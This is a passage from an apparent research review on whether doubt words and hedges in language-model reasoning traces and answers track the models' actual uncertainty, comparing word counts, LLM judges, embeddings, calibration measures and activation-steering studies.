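The extraction procedures described above estimate only the first term on the right, because they use only passages that the judge has already marked as doubtful and leave out every "wait" elsewhere. To estimate the left-hand side, a researcher could sample "wait"s at random from whole traces and have people label how each one is used.

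Many uses of these phrases probably don't express uncertainty. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found that the internal features that make "wait" more or less likely lead to several kinds of continuation, including expressing uncertainty, restarting from the beginning, recalling knowledge and double-checking. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts uses of "wait" by whether they come before or after the point where the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, the word can introduce an alternative or extend the current line of thought, as in "Wait, that's interesting." After the jump, it usually introduces a check or a restatement of a solution the model has already reached.

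The self-distillation paper has a similar gap with the word "alternatively". Qwen3-8B uses it far more than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which raises Qwen3-8B's $E(y)$, but the word is not among the fifteen common triggers of doubt for the Qwen3 family. A model can write "alternatively" to introduce a second method without questioning the first.

Kou and colleagues report real numbers for a related problem, with errors in place of doubts. They wrote pairs of solution beginnings, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and let the model continue each. In the reinforcement-trained OLMo-3, "wait" appeared within two sentences after 73.7% of the beginnings with an error and 25.4% of those without. If half of all beginnings contained an error, about 74% of the "wait"s would follow one. If only one in ten did, which may be more like ordinary reasoning, about 24% would, because most of the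 "wait"s would come from the many correct beginnings.

The word carries information in this test, since it appears about three times as often after an error. The strength of the signal varies with training. In the version of OLMo-3 before reinforcement learning, the two rates were 47.1% and 19.9%. A researcher would therefore need to repeat the test for each model. The test also covers only arithmetic mistakes that someone else put into the text.

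### Asking a model to judge the text

A language model acting as judge can read a word in context and recognise doubt that uses no listed word. One approach is to have the judge extract phrases without a fixed list. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) instructs its judge to extract any hedge that would also work in a sentence on another topic. In one of its examples, an answer begins "I'm almost certain I'm wrong, but maybe", and the judge should extract "I'm almost certain I'm wrong" as a single phrase, whereas a word list might count "almost certain" as a sign of confidence.

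Another way to measure verbal uncertainty is to score a whole answer. Ji and colleagues ask the judge for a "decisiveness" score between 0 and 1. The prompt includes scored examples about when a character in the television series *Criminal Minds* becomes a profiler. An answer with "I think" scores 0.8. One that starts "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" and adds "may be" scores 0.6. An answer that gives "either the first or second episode" scores only 0.5. A count of hedges would rank this last answer as the most confident of the three because it contains none from a typical list, but the judge is supposed to account for the two possibilities it leaves open.

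In the self-distillation paper, Kim and colleagues also asked a judge, GPT-5.4, for the total number of uncertainty expressions in each response. The average fell from 21.36 for the untrained baseline to 9.18 after self-distillation. The word counts fell too, so the two methods agree on the direction of the change. Their levels differ greatly, however, as the earlier test with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave an average of 182.5 listed words. The two averages may come from different problems, and a judge that has to return one total for a text of thousands of words may well miss many cases, so the averages do not show that only one listed word in nine expresses doubt. Still, a gap this large is a reason not to read $E(y)$ as a number of doubts.

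These two methods are also not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompt for GPT-5.4 gives "wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe" as examples of what to count, and all four are on the word list. If GPT-5.4 follows the prompt literally, it will reproduce some of the list's errors.

An audit by Kou and colleagues shows how far a judge can go wrong. A panel of human experts labelled whether each of 60 sentences from OLMo-3, before and after reinforcement learning, revised an earlier step. The experts didn't know which version had written each sentence. By their labels, the share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By the labels of a language model judging the same sentences, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. That model's agreement with the experts on individual sentences was moderate, with a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.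 By the labels of a second judge, with a kappa of 0.71, the share rose from 1.5% to 12.9%.

The first judge made most of its mistakes on one version of the model, where it marked revisions that the experts did not. Such errors don't cancel out, and they can reverse a comparison even when overall agreement seems acceptable. Sixty sentences are too few to show how often this happens, but the same risk applies whenever a judge compares models that write in different styles.

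### Comparing sentences with typical doubts

A third approach uses sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. This similarity is measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A researcher writes a list of typical expressions of doubt, embeds both the expressions and the text to be scored, and computes the similarity between the text and each expression.

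Ji and colleagues checked their judge's scores against scores based on two lists of phrases they wrote. One list has fifty expressions of personal uncertainty, such as "I simply don't know" and "My response would be a wild guess". The other covers uncertainty that everyone shares, such as "This is still an open question". They used each of the three scores to pick out very certain and very uncertain answers, and the differences in activations between those groups were similar whichever score they used. This suggests that the scores capture something in common at the extremes, though it doesn't show that they agree on ordinary answers.

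An embedding can recognise a paraphrase that a word list would miss, and it gives the same result every time. But it reflects everything in the text, including the topic, so a confident sentence about the limits of medical research may have an embedding similar to that of "More research is needed to answer that." The two lists also overlap. "I'm not aware of any definitive answer" appears on both, which makes it harder to separate a model's own ignorance from an open question. Most of the expressions suit short factual answers, and few resemble the doubts in a mathematics trace, such as "Wait, is that correct?"

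### One trace, several scores

Here is an invented trace about the lighthouse at Carrow Point, with numbered sentences:

> (1) The keeper retired in 1904 after thirty years' service, so he started in 1874. (2) Wait, the log also gives his age, which makes a handy check. (3) He was born in 1852 and started at 22, so 1874 is correct. (4) But was he the first keeper? (5) Something doesn't add up, because the lamp arrived in 1871. (6) Maybe it sat in storage for three years. (7) The lighthouse was first lit in 1874.

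Most readers would find the doubt in sentences 4 to 6. The word counts below are calculated from the lists, but the results for the judges and the embeddings are plausible values chosen for illustration.

| Method | What it registers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original thirteen words | "wait", "check", "correct", "maybe" | 4 |
| Ten words, $E(y)$ | "wait", "check", "maybe" | 3 |
| Hedge list for moral verdicts | "maybe" | 1 |
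| Markers at the start of a sentence | Sentences 2 and 4 | 2 of 7 sentences |
| Judge extracting doubtful passages | Sentences 4, 5 and 6 | 3 |
| Judge scoring the whole trace | The loose end about the lamp | 0.4 (1 = most doubtful) |
| Judge scoring only sentence 7 | No doubt | 0 |
| Similarity to typical doubts | Sentence 5 most strongly | Average 0.28, highest 0.55 |

The thirteen-word list counts "correct" as a sign of doubt even though it appears in the most confident sentence of the trace. The embedding result depends on whether the researcher averages the values for all sentences or takes the highest one, and the judge's score depends on whether the judge is given the reasoning or only the answer.

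The ten-word list and the extracting judge both give a count of 3, but they agree on only one sentence. Two of the three listed words are in sentence 2, which expresses no doubt, and the list misses the doubts in sentences 4 and 5. Two methods can give matching totals, or totals that rise and fall together across models, without finding the same doubts, so researchers have to compare them passage by passage.

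## Do doubt words in reasoning rise and fall with uncertainty?

On average, doubt words rise and fall with uncertainty. Reasoning models write more of them on harder problems, in traces that end in wrong answers, and when nobody has shown them the solution. But these conditions also tend to make traces longer, and models learn much of their doubt vocabulary from training data. The averages are therefore better evidence about groups of traces from one model than about a single doubt word, such as one "wait".

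### Harder problems and smaller models

Kim and colleagues counted epistemic tokens, such as "wait" and "perhaps", in the output of three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. These are Qwen models trained on traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They wrote more epistemic tokens on AIME24 and AIME25 than on two easier sets, MATH500 and AMC23. On AIME24, the smallest model wrote "wait" 75% more often than the largest, and "perhaps" 235% more often. Kim and colleagues conclude that these words reflect the models' uncertainty.

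However, these are counts per response, and responses were also longer on harder problems and in smaller models. If the smallest model's responses were 75% longer than the largest model's (a hypothetical figure), "wait" would be no more frequent per word in them, though "perhaps" would still be about 1.9 times as frequent. The two words also increased by such different amounts that they can't both be proportional to uncertainty.

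Length can distort even measures that aren't counts. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems and scored each trace by its least confident stretch of 2,048 tokens. A longer trace has more such stretches, so its lowest value tends to be lower by chance alone. After Mallappa accounted for length, the score carried no information about correctness.

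Difficulty is only a stand-in for uncertainty. It works as a basic check, since a count of doubt words that did not rise between easy problems and ones the model usually fails would be a poor measure. But harder problems also require more steps and more ideas to try. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that generating hypotheses takes up a larger share of the reasoning as problems get harder and traces get longer. A model that writes "maybe the sequence is periodic" is proposing something to test, and it may have no doubt about its work so far.

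A problem's inherent difficulty is also distinct from how difficult it is for a particular model. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod and Stechly (2025) trained models from scratch on the steps of a maze-search algorithm, so they knew exactly how much work each maze required. On mazes unlike the training examples, the length of the models' traces matched the required work only loosely, and the few clear matches were on mazes close to the training data. A model could therefore be less certain about a simple but unfamiliar problem than about a complicated one it has seen many times.

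Comparing several attempts at the same problem removes these differences. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that harder questions need longer thinking, but that shorter attempts at the same question are preferable. If a model keeps writing because it is unsure, dividing the number of doubt words by length removes part of the uncertainty signal along with the distortion caused by length.

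### Showing the model the solution

A stronger test keeps the problems the same and changes what the model knows about them. Kim and colleagues did this in their self-distillation paper, using 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in one to four of eight attempts. Adding a full solution to the prompt sharply reduced the model's use of doubt words. The researchers also tried adding either the same solution without its thinking or a response the model had written earlier with access to the full solution.

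| Added to the prompt | Answers right | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its thinking | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Regenerated response | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution, the fall in the count is the product of the falls in length and density:

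$$\frac{182.5}{8.8} = \frac{13{,}054}{1{,}873} \times \frac{13.98}{4.70} \approx 7.0 \times 3.0$$

On a logarithmic scale, where the effects of length and density add, shorter responses account for about 64% of the fall and lower density for 36%. For the regenerated response, length accounts for about 76%.

The threefold drop in density is good evidence that the use of doubt words depends on uncertainty, because the model and problems stayed the same. The model is unlikely to have been imitating the prompt. The full solution included a long piece of thinking, presumably with many doubt words, so copying its style would have raised the density.

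The result was different when the prompt included the solution without its thinking. The share of right answers rose from 30% to 78%, but the density of doubt words fell by only 5%. If these words measured uncertainty about the answer, they should have become much rarer. The model may have worked through the problem again and doubted its own steps, even with the answer in the prompt, or it may have written in its usual style, and the counts can't show which.

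An instruction can also change the density of doubt words. With the full solution still in the prompt, Kim and colleagues asked the model to solve the problem from scratch in detail and to "include as much uncertainty or ambiguity" as it could. The average count rose from 8.8 to 31.4 and the length to 3,098 tokens, so density more than doubled to 10.1 per thousand tokens. This increase is over half the difference in density between having the full solution and having none, although the model had the same information as before. Cronbach and Meehl's warning about coaching applies here, because asking the model to express uncertainty raised its score on the measure.

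Token probabilities from the same experiment give some support for a link between doubt words and uncertainty. Average next-token entropy fell from 0.385 without the solution to 0.218 with it. In the unguided responses, entropy at the doubt words averaged 1.34, about 3.5 times the overall average. Doubt words therefore tend to appear where the model could continue in several ways. But many of them open sentences, where several continuations are usually possible anyway. Comparing them with other sentence openings, such as "so" and "now", would show how much of the difference is specific to doubt.

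### Right and wrong answers

Doubt words also appear at a higher rate in traces that end in wrong answers. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found this for hedges and for markers such as "alternatively". *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found that incorrect mathematical explanations had more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", per hundred words, while correct ones had a higher rate of "because" and "therefore".

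*Oops, Wait* measures how probable a word is instead of counting how often it appears. On 230 mathematics and science questions, the researchers recorded the model's next-token probabilities after each blank line, where a new step usually begins. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the probability of "wait" averaged 15.4% in correct traces and 25.8% in incorrect ones. In another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, the probability of "alternatively" averaged 7.8% in correct traces and 17.8% in incorrect ones. In both models, "therefore" was more probable in correct traces.

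The researchers then subtracted the probability of words linked to wrong answers from that of words linked to right ones, and compared the difference with the model's stated confidence. The correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 across four models. The researchers seem to have averaged the traces within each confidence category first, because the reported rank correlations have exactly the values that five or six data points would produce. The correlations therefore probably overstate the link for individual traces. When the researchers measured confidence by the probabilities of the tokens in each trace, the correlations were 0.53 to 0.72.

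The absence of doubt words may be more informative than their number. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with a separate list of hedges for each model. Of the 1,384 traces with no hedges, 96.1% ended in the right answer, compared with about 80% of all traces. The researchers checked the 54 apparent errors by hand and blamed 46 of them on faulty grading or ambiguous questions, which raises the figure to 99.4%. They did not check the answers marked right, so the correction could only raise the figure.

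The share of traces with no hedges ranges from 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models' developers release only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave hedges out. Traces without hedges are also likely to be short and to concern easy questions.

For traces with hedges, Pandey and colleagues divide the number of hedges by one plus the number of checking phrases. This ratio separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.751, against 0.696 for trace length, so the wording seems to carry some information that length doesn't. Pandey and colleagues count "let me check" as a sign that the model is dealing with its doubt, whereas Kim and colleagues count the word "check" as a sign of doubt.

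### How often the doubts are justified

Kim and colleagues also tested whether models express doubt when their reasoning is wrong. They took 80 responses from each of four reasoning models and located a suspicion-based doubt in each response. GPT-5, given the correct answer, then judged whether the reasoning just before the doubt was wrong. It was wrong in 37.3% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 23.9% for the 32B version, 20.5% for Qwen3-8B and 15.8% for Qwen3-14B. The average is 24.4%, so about three out of four doubts followed correct reasoning.

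This result measures how often the doubts fell on real errors, but does not directly show whether they reflected the model's internal estimate. Suppose a model writes "Wait, is that correct?" whenever it internally puts the chance of an error at one in four. If that estimate is well calibrated, about 25% of its doubts will fall on real errors, even though its words track the estimate perfectly. But a model that inserts the same sentence at random will also score about 25% if a quarter of its reasoning is on a wrong path.

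Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often the reasoning is wrong where the model expresses no doubt, but Kim and colleagues sampled only points with doubt. Kou and colleagues' experiment with planted errors suggests that the words carry some information. Even so, the rarer errors are, the smaller the share of doubts that will fall on one. Larger models could therefore have less accurate doubts simply because they make fewer errors, which may be why the larger model in each family scored lower.

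### Before and after the answer is settled

A "wait" can indicate different things depending on where it appears in a trace. To find out when a model arrives at its answer, *Oops, Wait* cuts traces off at successive points, asks the model for an answer, and records the probability the model gives to the correct one. In traces that reached the correct answer, this probability typically jumped at one point instead of climbing steadily. The paper places the jump where the average of the next four measurements exceeds the average of the previous four by the most. It calls a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and a later one, where the model usually rechecks its result, a "recall".

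They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000. In correct traces, s1.1 wrote roughly 1.5 times as many "wait"s as the DeepSeek model before the jump and a similar number after it. But a "wait" in the DeepSeek model was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the right answer, within a window of 384 tokens. In incorrect traces, the DeepSeek model wrote more "wait"s than s1.1. The researchers suggest that the small training set taught s1.1 to use the word often, but not when to use it.

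These results are correlational, so they don't show that "wait" caused the rises. The labels also depend only on timing, so a "wait" that introduces an interesting observation counts as a rethink if it comes before the jump, and one that expresses serious doubt counts as a recall if it comes after.

Even so, "wait" is common when the model already gives the right answer a high probability. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* similarly found that in three models, "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers at the start of sentences both before and after the model settled on an answer. A total count of these words therefore includes routine checking of a settled answer as well as reconsideration of an open question.

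Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, try to separate useful "wait"s from wasteful ones by how probable the word was when the model wrote it. They compare each token's log probability $\ell_t$ with the mean $\bar{\ell}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ for the whole response:

$$\text{NormLP}_t = \frac{\ell_t - \bar{\ell}}{\sigma_\ell}$$

A positive score means the token was more predictable than average for that response. In one trace from Qwen-4B, the model had to apply an invented operation to two fractions, and it wrote "wait" 17 times. Zeng and colleagues examine four of these. After two early ones, with scores of +0.47 and +0.22, the model returned to the definition of the operation, and the researchers call them productive. The ninth scored −3.87 and introduced confusion about whether both fractions had to be in simplest form.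 The twelfth, which scored −4.13, came after the model had found the right answer, 49, and led to about 700 more tokens of fruitless checking.

This is only one trace, and its labels are debatable. Zeng and colleagues say that the first "wait" uncovered a misinterpretation, but the model wrote the same formula before and after it. A low score can also occur without doubt, because an improbable "wait" may partly be an unlucky random draw that the model then had to continue from. The example is useful mainly as a warning that one model can write the same word for very different reasons within a few hundred tokens.

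### Changes of approach

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied a rarer event, in which a model changes its strategy partway through a trace. A trace counted only if it contained a cue such as "wait" and GPT-4o judged that the strategy had really changed. The researchers trained fairly small Qwen2.5 and Llama models by reinforcement learning and collected over a million traces on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. They found such shifts in 6.31% of traces.

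Shifts were rarely associated with better answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14.4% of traces with a shift and 32.7% of those without. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in which problems lead to shifts. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem and the temperature, the estimated difference fell from 18 percentage points to 8. The crossword results are harder to interpret because the paper reports shifted traces as 10.5 points more accurate in one analysis and 6.2 points less accurate in another.

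Kim and colleagues cite the study as showing that markers such as "wait" emerge from high-entropy states, but its results are mixed. In mathematics, an increase of one standard deviation in a trace's average next-token entropy was associated with 42% lower odds of a shift. In crosswords the odds roughly doubled, and in Rush Hour they rose by 19%. Across all three, the odds were 23% lower, but the confidence interval included the possibility of no effect. These figures average entropy over a whole trace, so they can't show whether a shift began at an uncertain moment. They are compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding of high entropy at individual doubt words.

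The model's own shifts in approach didn't reliably help uncertain traces either. Among the fifth of mathematics traces with the highest entropy, those with a shift were 7.4 percentage points less accurate, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. When the researchers made the model try again with a cue to reconsider, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The gains were larger for high-entropy traces, so high entropy helped identify answers worth reconsidering.

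### Doubt words learned from training data

Training affects which doubt words a model uses and how often. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on LIMO, a set of 800 traces from strong reasoning models. A LIMO trace contains "wait" 77 times on average but "perhaps" relatively rarely. After fine-tuning, smaller models again wrote more doubt words than larger ones, but the increase was mainly in "wait", whereas the small DeepSeek distillation had shown a much larger increase in "perhaps".

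The comparisons in *Oops, Wait* also suggest that training affects which words are linked to wrong answers more than model size does. The words most strongly linked to wrong answers were almost the same in DeepSeek distillations with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They differed more among three 32-billion-parameter models built from the same Qwen model with different later training.

Kim and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B uses far more doubt words with its thinking mode on than with it off, even though the parameters, and so whatever knowledge they store, are the same in both modes. A difference in doubt words between two models or two modes may therefore reflect writing habits. Comparisons are more informative when the model, settings and problem stay the same and only the available information changes.

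## Do hedged answers match the model's uncertainty about the answer?

Hedging in a model's final answers matches its uncertainty only roughly. The presence of a hedge is some indication of how consistently the model would give the same answer again. The choice of hedge indicates much less, and it varies with the subject, the instructions, the model's training and the language of the question.

Final answers are easier to study than reasoning traces, because each usually makes one claim that researchers can mark right or wrong.

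### How often answers with a given phrase are right

An epistemic marker is a phrase that expresses some degree of certainty, from "definitely" to "I'm not sure". Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, define the *marker confidence* of such a phrase as the accuracy of the answers that contain it:

$$\text{Conf}(W, D, M) = \frac{\text{right answers containing } W}{\text{all answers containing } W}$$

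Here $W$ is the phrase, $D$ the dataset and $M$ the model. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a banana can get a virus, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers, 20 of which were right, so the marker confidence is 64.5%. Because there are so few answers, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 48% to 81%.

The definition doesn't depend on what people mean by the phrase. If a model consistently wrote "fairly certain" only in its least certain answers, the phrase would still be useful.

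To find out whether models are consistent, Liu and colleagues tested seven of them on seven datasets covering general knowledge, arithmetic, medicine and law. They prompted the models to include exactly one marker in every answer, so the results show which marker a model picks when it has to use one, not whether it hedges unprompted.

The researchers measured each phrase's accuracy on one set of questions and used that accuracy to predict how often new answers containing the phrase would be correct. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 8.2 percentage points when the new questions came from the same dataset, and 17.7 points when they came from a different one. When models were asked for a number, the percentages they gave had a gap of 16.6 points. This comparison favours the phrases, because the researchers fitted the phrases' values to marked answers but did not adjust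 the stated percentages.

The accuracy of answers that use a given phrase largely depends on the difficulty of the dataset. Across datasets, it correlated at 0.76 on average with the model's overall accuracy, so answers with "probably" are right more often on easy questions than on hard ones. Ranking the phrases by accuracy also gave different orders on different datasets. The average rank correlation between two datasets was only 0.21, so a phrase that accompanies a model's better answers in law may accompany its worse ones in medicine. The correlation was still 0.21 when the researchers kept only phrases with at least 100 uses, which reduces the chance variation found in small samples, where ten uses of a phrase leave a margin of about 23 points.

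Liu and colleagues also count it as a failure that a phrase had an accuracy below 10% in only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset. That standard seems too strict. The questions had two to five options, so guessing would give an accuracy of at least 20%, and a phrase could fall below 10% only if the model were systematically wrong when using it.

### How consistently the model gives those answers

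*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, by Liu and Cohan, replaces correctness with consistency. For each sentence $s$ in an answer, the researchers sample $K$ more answers to the same question, and a judge model decides which of them contradict the sentence:

$$\text{conf}(s) = 1 - \frac{\text{sampled answers that contradict } s}{K}$$

If the answer is "It was probably 1874" and four of ten further answers give another year, the confidence is 0.6. The *marker internal confidence* of "probably" is the average of this confidence over all sentences where the model uses the word.

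The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a model writes "I believe" in 20 answers and would give the same answers every time it was asked. Ten are correct, and ten are wrong because the model learned them from misprints. The marker confidence of "I believe" is then 50%, but its marker internal confidence is 100%. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs marker confidence, because it measures accuracy. Marker internal confidence measures consistency, which is closer to the hidden epistemic state, but it is still calculated from the spread of sampled answers and has the usual weaknesses of sampling.

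Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to use at most one marker per sentence, and only when uncertain. They counted the absence of a marker as a separate marker. The table gives plain averages over the models in each study. "Variation" is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| | Marker confidence | Marker internal confidence |
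|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, same dataset | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Prediction error, different dataset | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Variation of one phrase across datasets | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Variation among phrases within a dataset | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rank correlation of phrases between datasets | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Correlation with accuracy across datasets | 0.76 | 0.52 |

The two studies calculate prediction error differently, so the first two rows are comparable only within a column. In both studies, the same phrase varied across datasets about as much as different phrases varied within a dataset. The confidence of individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1 within a task, so a narrow range of confidence can't explain the small differences between phrases.

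The largest difference is in the ranking of phrases, which looks much more stable for marker internal confidence, mostly because of the contrast between answers with a marker and answers without one. When Liu and Cohan left out the unmarked answers, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not really change for Qwen3-1.7B. The earlier study required a marker in every answer, which removed most of this contrast and may explain its low figure.

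The seventh measure in the 2026 study correlates a phrase's internal confidence with how well the model's wording, as people would read it, matched the model's consistency on each dataset. The correlation ranged from 0.68 for the smallest Qwen3 model to −0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash. High internal confidence for a phrase therefore doesn't show that people can judge the model's consistency from its wording.

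Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt that told models they were good at sensing their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this prompt brings hedging closer to what human readers expect, but in Liu and Cohan's tests it made the phrases less distinct. For Llama 3.1 8B, the variation among phrases within a dataset fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

### A direction that controls hedging

Ji and colleagues score the verbal uncertainty of the whole answer instead of a phrase. A judge model estimates the probability that a listener would assign to the claim, and the score is one minus that probability.

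For Llama 3.1 8B, verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy correlated at 0.59 on TriviaQA (trivia questions), 0.38 on NQ-Open (real search queries), and 0.05 on PopQA. The model declined to answer 42.8% of the PopQA questions, which probably explains part of the low correlation there. A consistent refusal sounds very uncertain but has a semantic entropy of zero, so it lowers the correlation. On PopQA, the 70-billion-parameter version declined only 14.0% and had a correlation of 0.59. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral 7B declined 15.4% and had a correlation of only 0.15.

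The researchers then looked for hedging in the activations. They collected the questions that a model had answered with the most verbal uncertainty and those it had answered with the least. At each layer $\ell$, they took the activation $h^{(\ell)}$ at the last token of the question, before the model had written any of its answer. They averaged these activations within each group, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1:

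$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{\bar{h}^{(\ell)}_{\text{uncertain}} - \bar{h}^{(\ell)}_{\text{certain}}}{\lVert \bar{h}^{(\ell)}_{\text{uncertain}} - \bar{h}^{(\ell)}_{\text{certain}} \rVert}$$

This is called a difference-in-means direction. From the middle layers onwards, the directions from the three datasets were similar. To test whether the direction affects the wording, the researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations:

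$$h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, r^{(\ell)}$$

Positive values of $\alpha$ made the answers more hesitant and negative values made them more assertive, in all three models and on all three datasets. Qwen2.5's answers changed much less, which Ji and colleagues attribute to its larger activations, since a step of fixed length changes them proportionally less.

They used the direction to reduce confident hallucinations, meaning wrong answers with little verbal uncertainty. When a detector flagged an answer as a likely hallucination, they steered with a strength that depended on the gap between the question's semantic entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and its verbal uncertainty:

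$$\alpha(x) = \text{clip}\big(\text{SU}(x) - \text{VU}(x),\ 0,\ \alpha_{\max}\big)$$

The clip function sets negative gaps to zero and caps large ones. If the answers to a question vary widely but sound assertive, the gap is large and the model gets a strong push towards hedging. The table shows percentages of all responses, averaged over the three datasets.

| | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Refusals | Right answers |
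|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Before steering, the two columns for wrong answers are the same because the models rarely hedged a wrong answer without refusing altogether. Steering reduced confident wrong answers by about 30% on average, with a small loss of right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 percentage points. Of that drop, 6.7 points came from answers that were no longer wrong, mainly because the model now declined to answer, and 3.4 points came from wrong answers that it now hedged. Much of the benefit therefore came from refusals, although the method aims to make models express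 finer degrees of doubt.

Random vectors of the same strength also reduced confident wrong answers, so the direction itself accounts for only part of the headline reduction. On TriviaQA, confident wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 23.3% to 19.0% with the direction and to 20.1% with random vectors, which is about three quarters of the direction's effect. The direction made a much larger difference on NQ-Open, where the rate fell from 40.2% to 26.2%, compared with 35.2% for random vectors.

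Steering raised the average correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.34 to 0.55. The researchers set the steering strength for each question from its semantic entropy, so the missing information about uncertainty came from them rather than from the direction, which only turned the steering into hedging.

A direction inside a model may therefore control how hesitantly the model words its answers without encoding how uncertain it is. Ji and colleagues found their direction by contrasting assertive with hesitant wording, so it could easily represent only that contrast. One way to test whether it represents more would be to steer the model along it and sample the answers again. If the direction encoded the model's estimate of its own reliability, steering might also change how much the answers vary or which questions the model gets wrong.

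An answer's wording is still related to its reliability. Verbal uncertainty alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.76 across nine combinations of model and dataset, and it did better than semantic entropy in five. Part of that success may come from how the researchers count refusals, which sound uncertain and are treated as free of hallucination.

### Certainty as the default

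Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, used short stories to control whether a model has grounds for certainty. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil *is* in the blue box. If it rules out only white, the pencil *might* be there. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, 150 stories that settle the answer and 300 that leave it open, with its reasoning mode off.

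The model did well on stories where the answer was certain. On stories where it was uncertain, the model was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence in words, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The 14% excludes 61 replies that listed all the possible boxes or just repeated the story.

The figure for ratings may overstate the problem. The prompt asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer to the yes-or-no question without giving the answer, so a model that was sure the question had no definite answer could reasonably have replied "5". But the researchers counted even a 4 as uncertain, which makes the model look better.

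To find the mechanism, they used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break down a layer's feed-forward computation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were more active in one kind of story and made "is" or "might" more likely as the next word. Then they changed the activity of the 20 highest-ranked features of each kind.

For the uncertain stories, Mazzaccara and colleagues used only the 206 that the model had answered correctly. When they switched off the 20 uncertainty features, the share of these stories that the model answered with suitable doubt fell from 99% to zero. When they switched off the 20 certainty features, the model still answered every certain story correctly. Switching off random features made no difference for either set of stories. They conclude that certainty is the model's default, supported by many shared features,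 and that a small group of uncertainty features has to override it. This group made up 16.9% of the total feature activity in the stories where the model was wrongly certain, and 30.2% in the uncertain stories it answered well.

Strengthening the same 20 features to two and a half times their normal activity changed 32 of 34 wrongly certain answers to uncertain ones. It had a smaller effect on other forms of expression. At three times their normal activity, the features turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know". Strengthening them also raised accuracy on uncertain stories translated into Italian, from 43.9% to 57.2%, and Chinese, from 64.1% to 70.6%.

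They had almost no effect on ratings. Only 1 of 241 wrong "5"s dropped to a lower number. This would make sense if the features shaped the wording of answers and had little to do with a general estimate of reliability. But the model already gave "5" an average probability of 0.95 in these cases, so the rating would have been hard to shift anyway.

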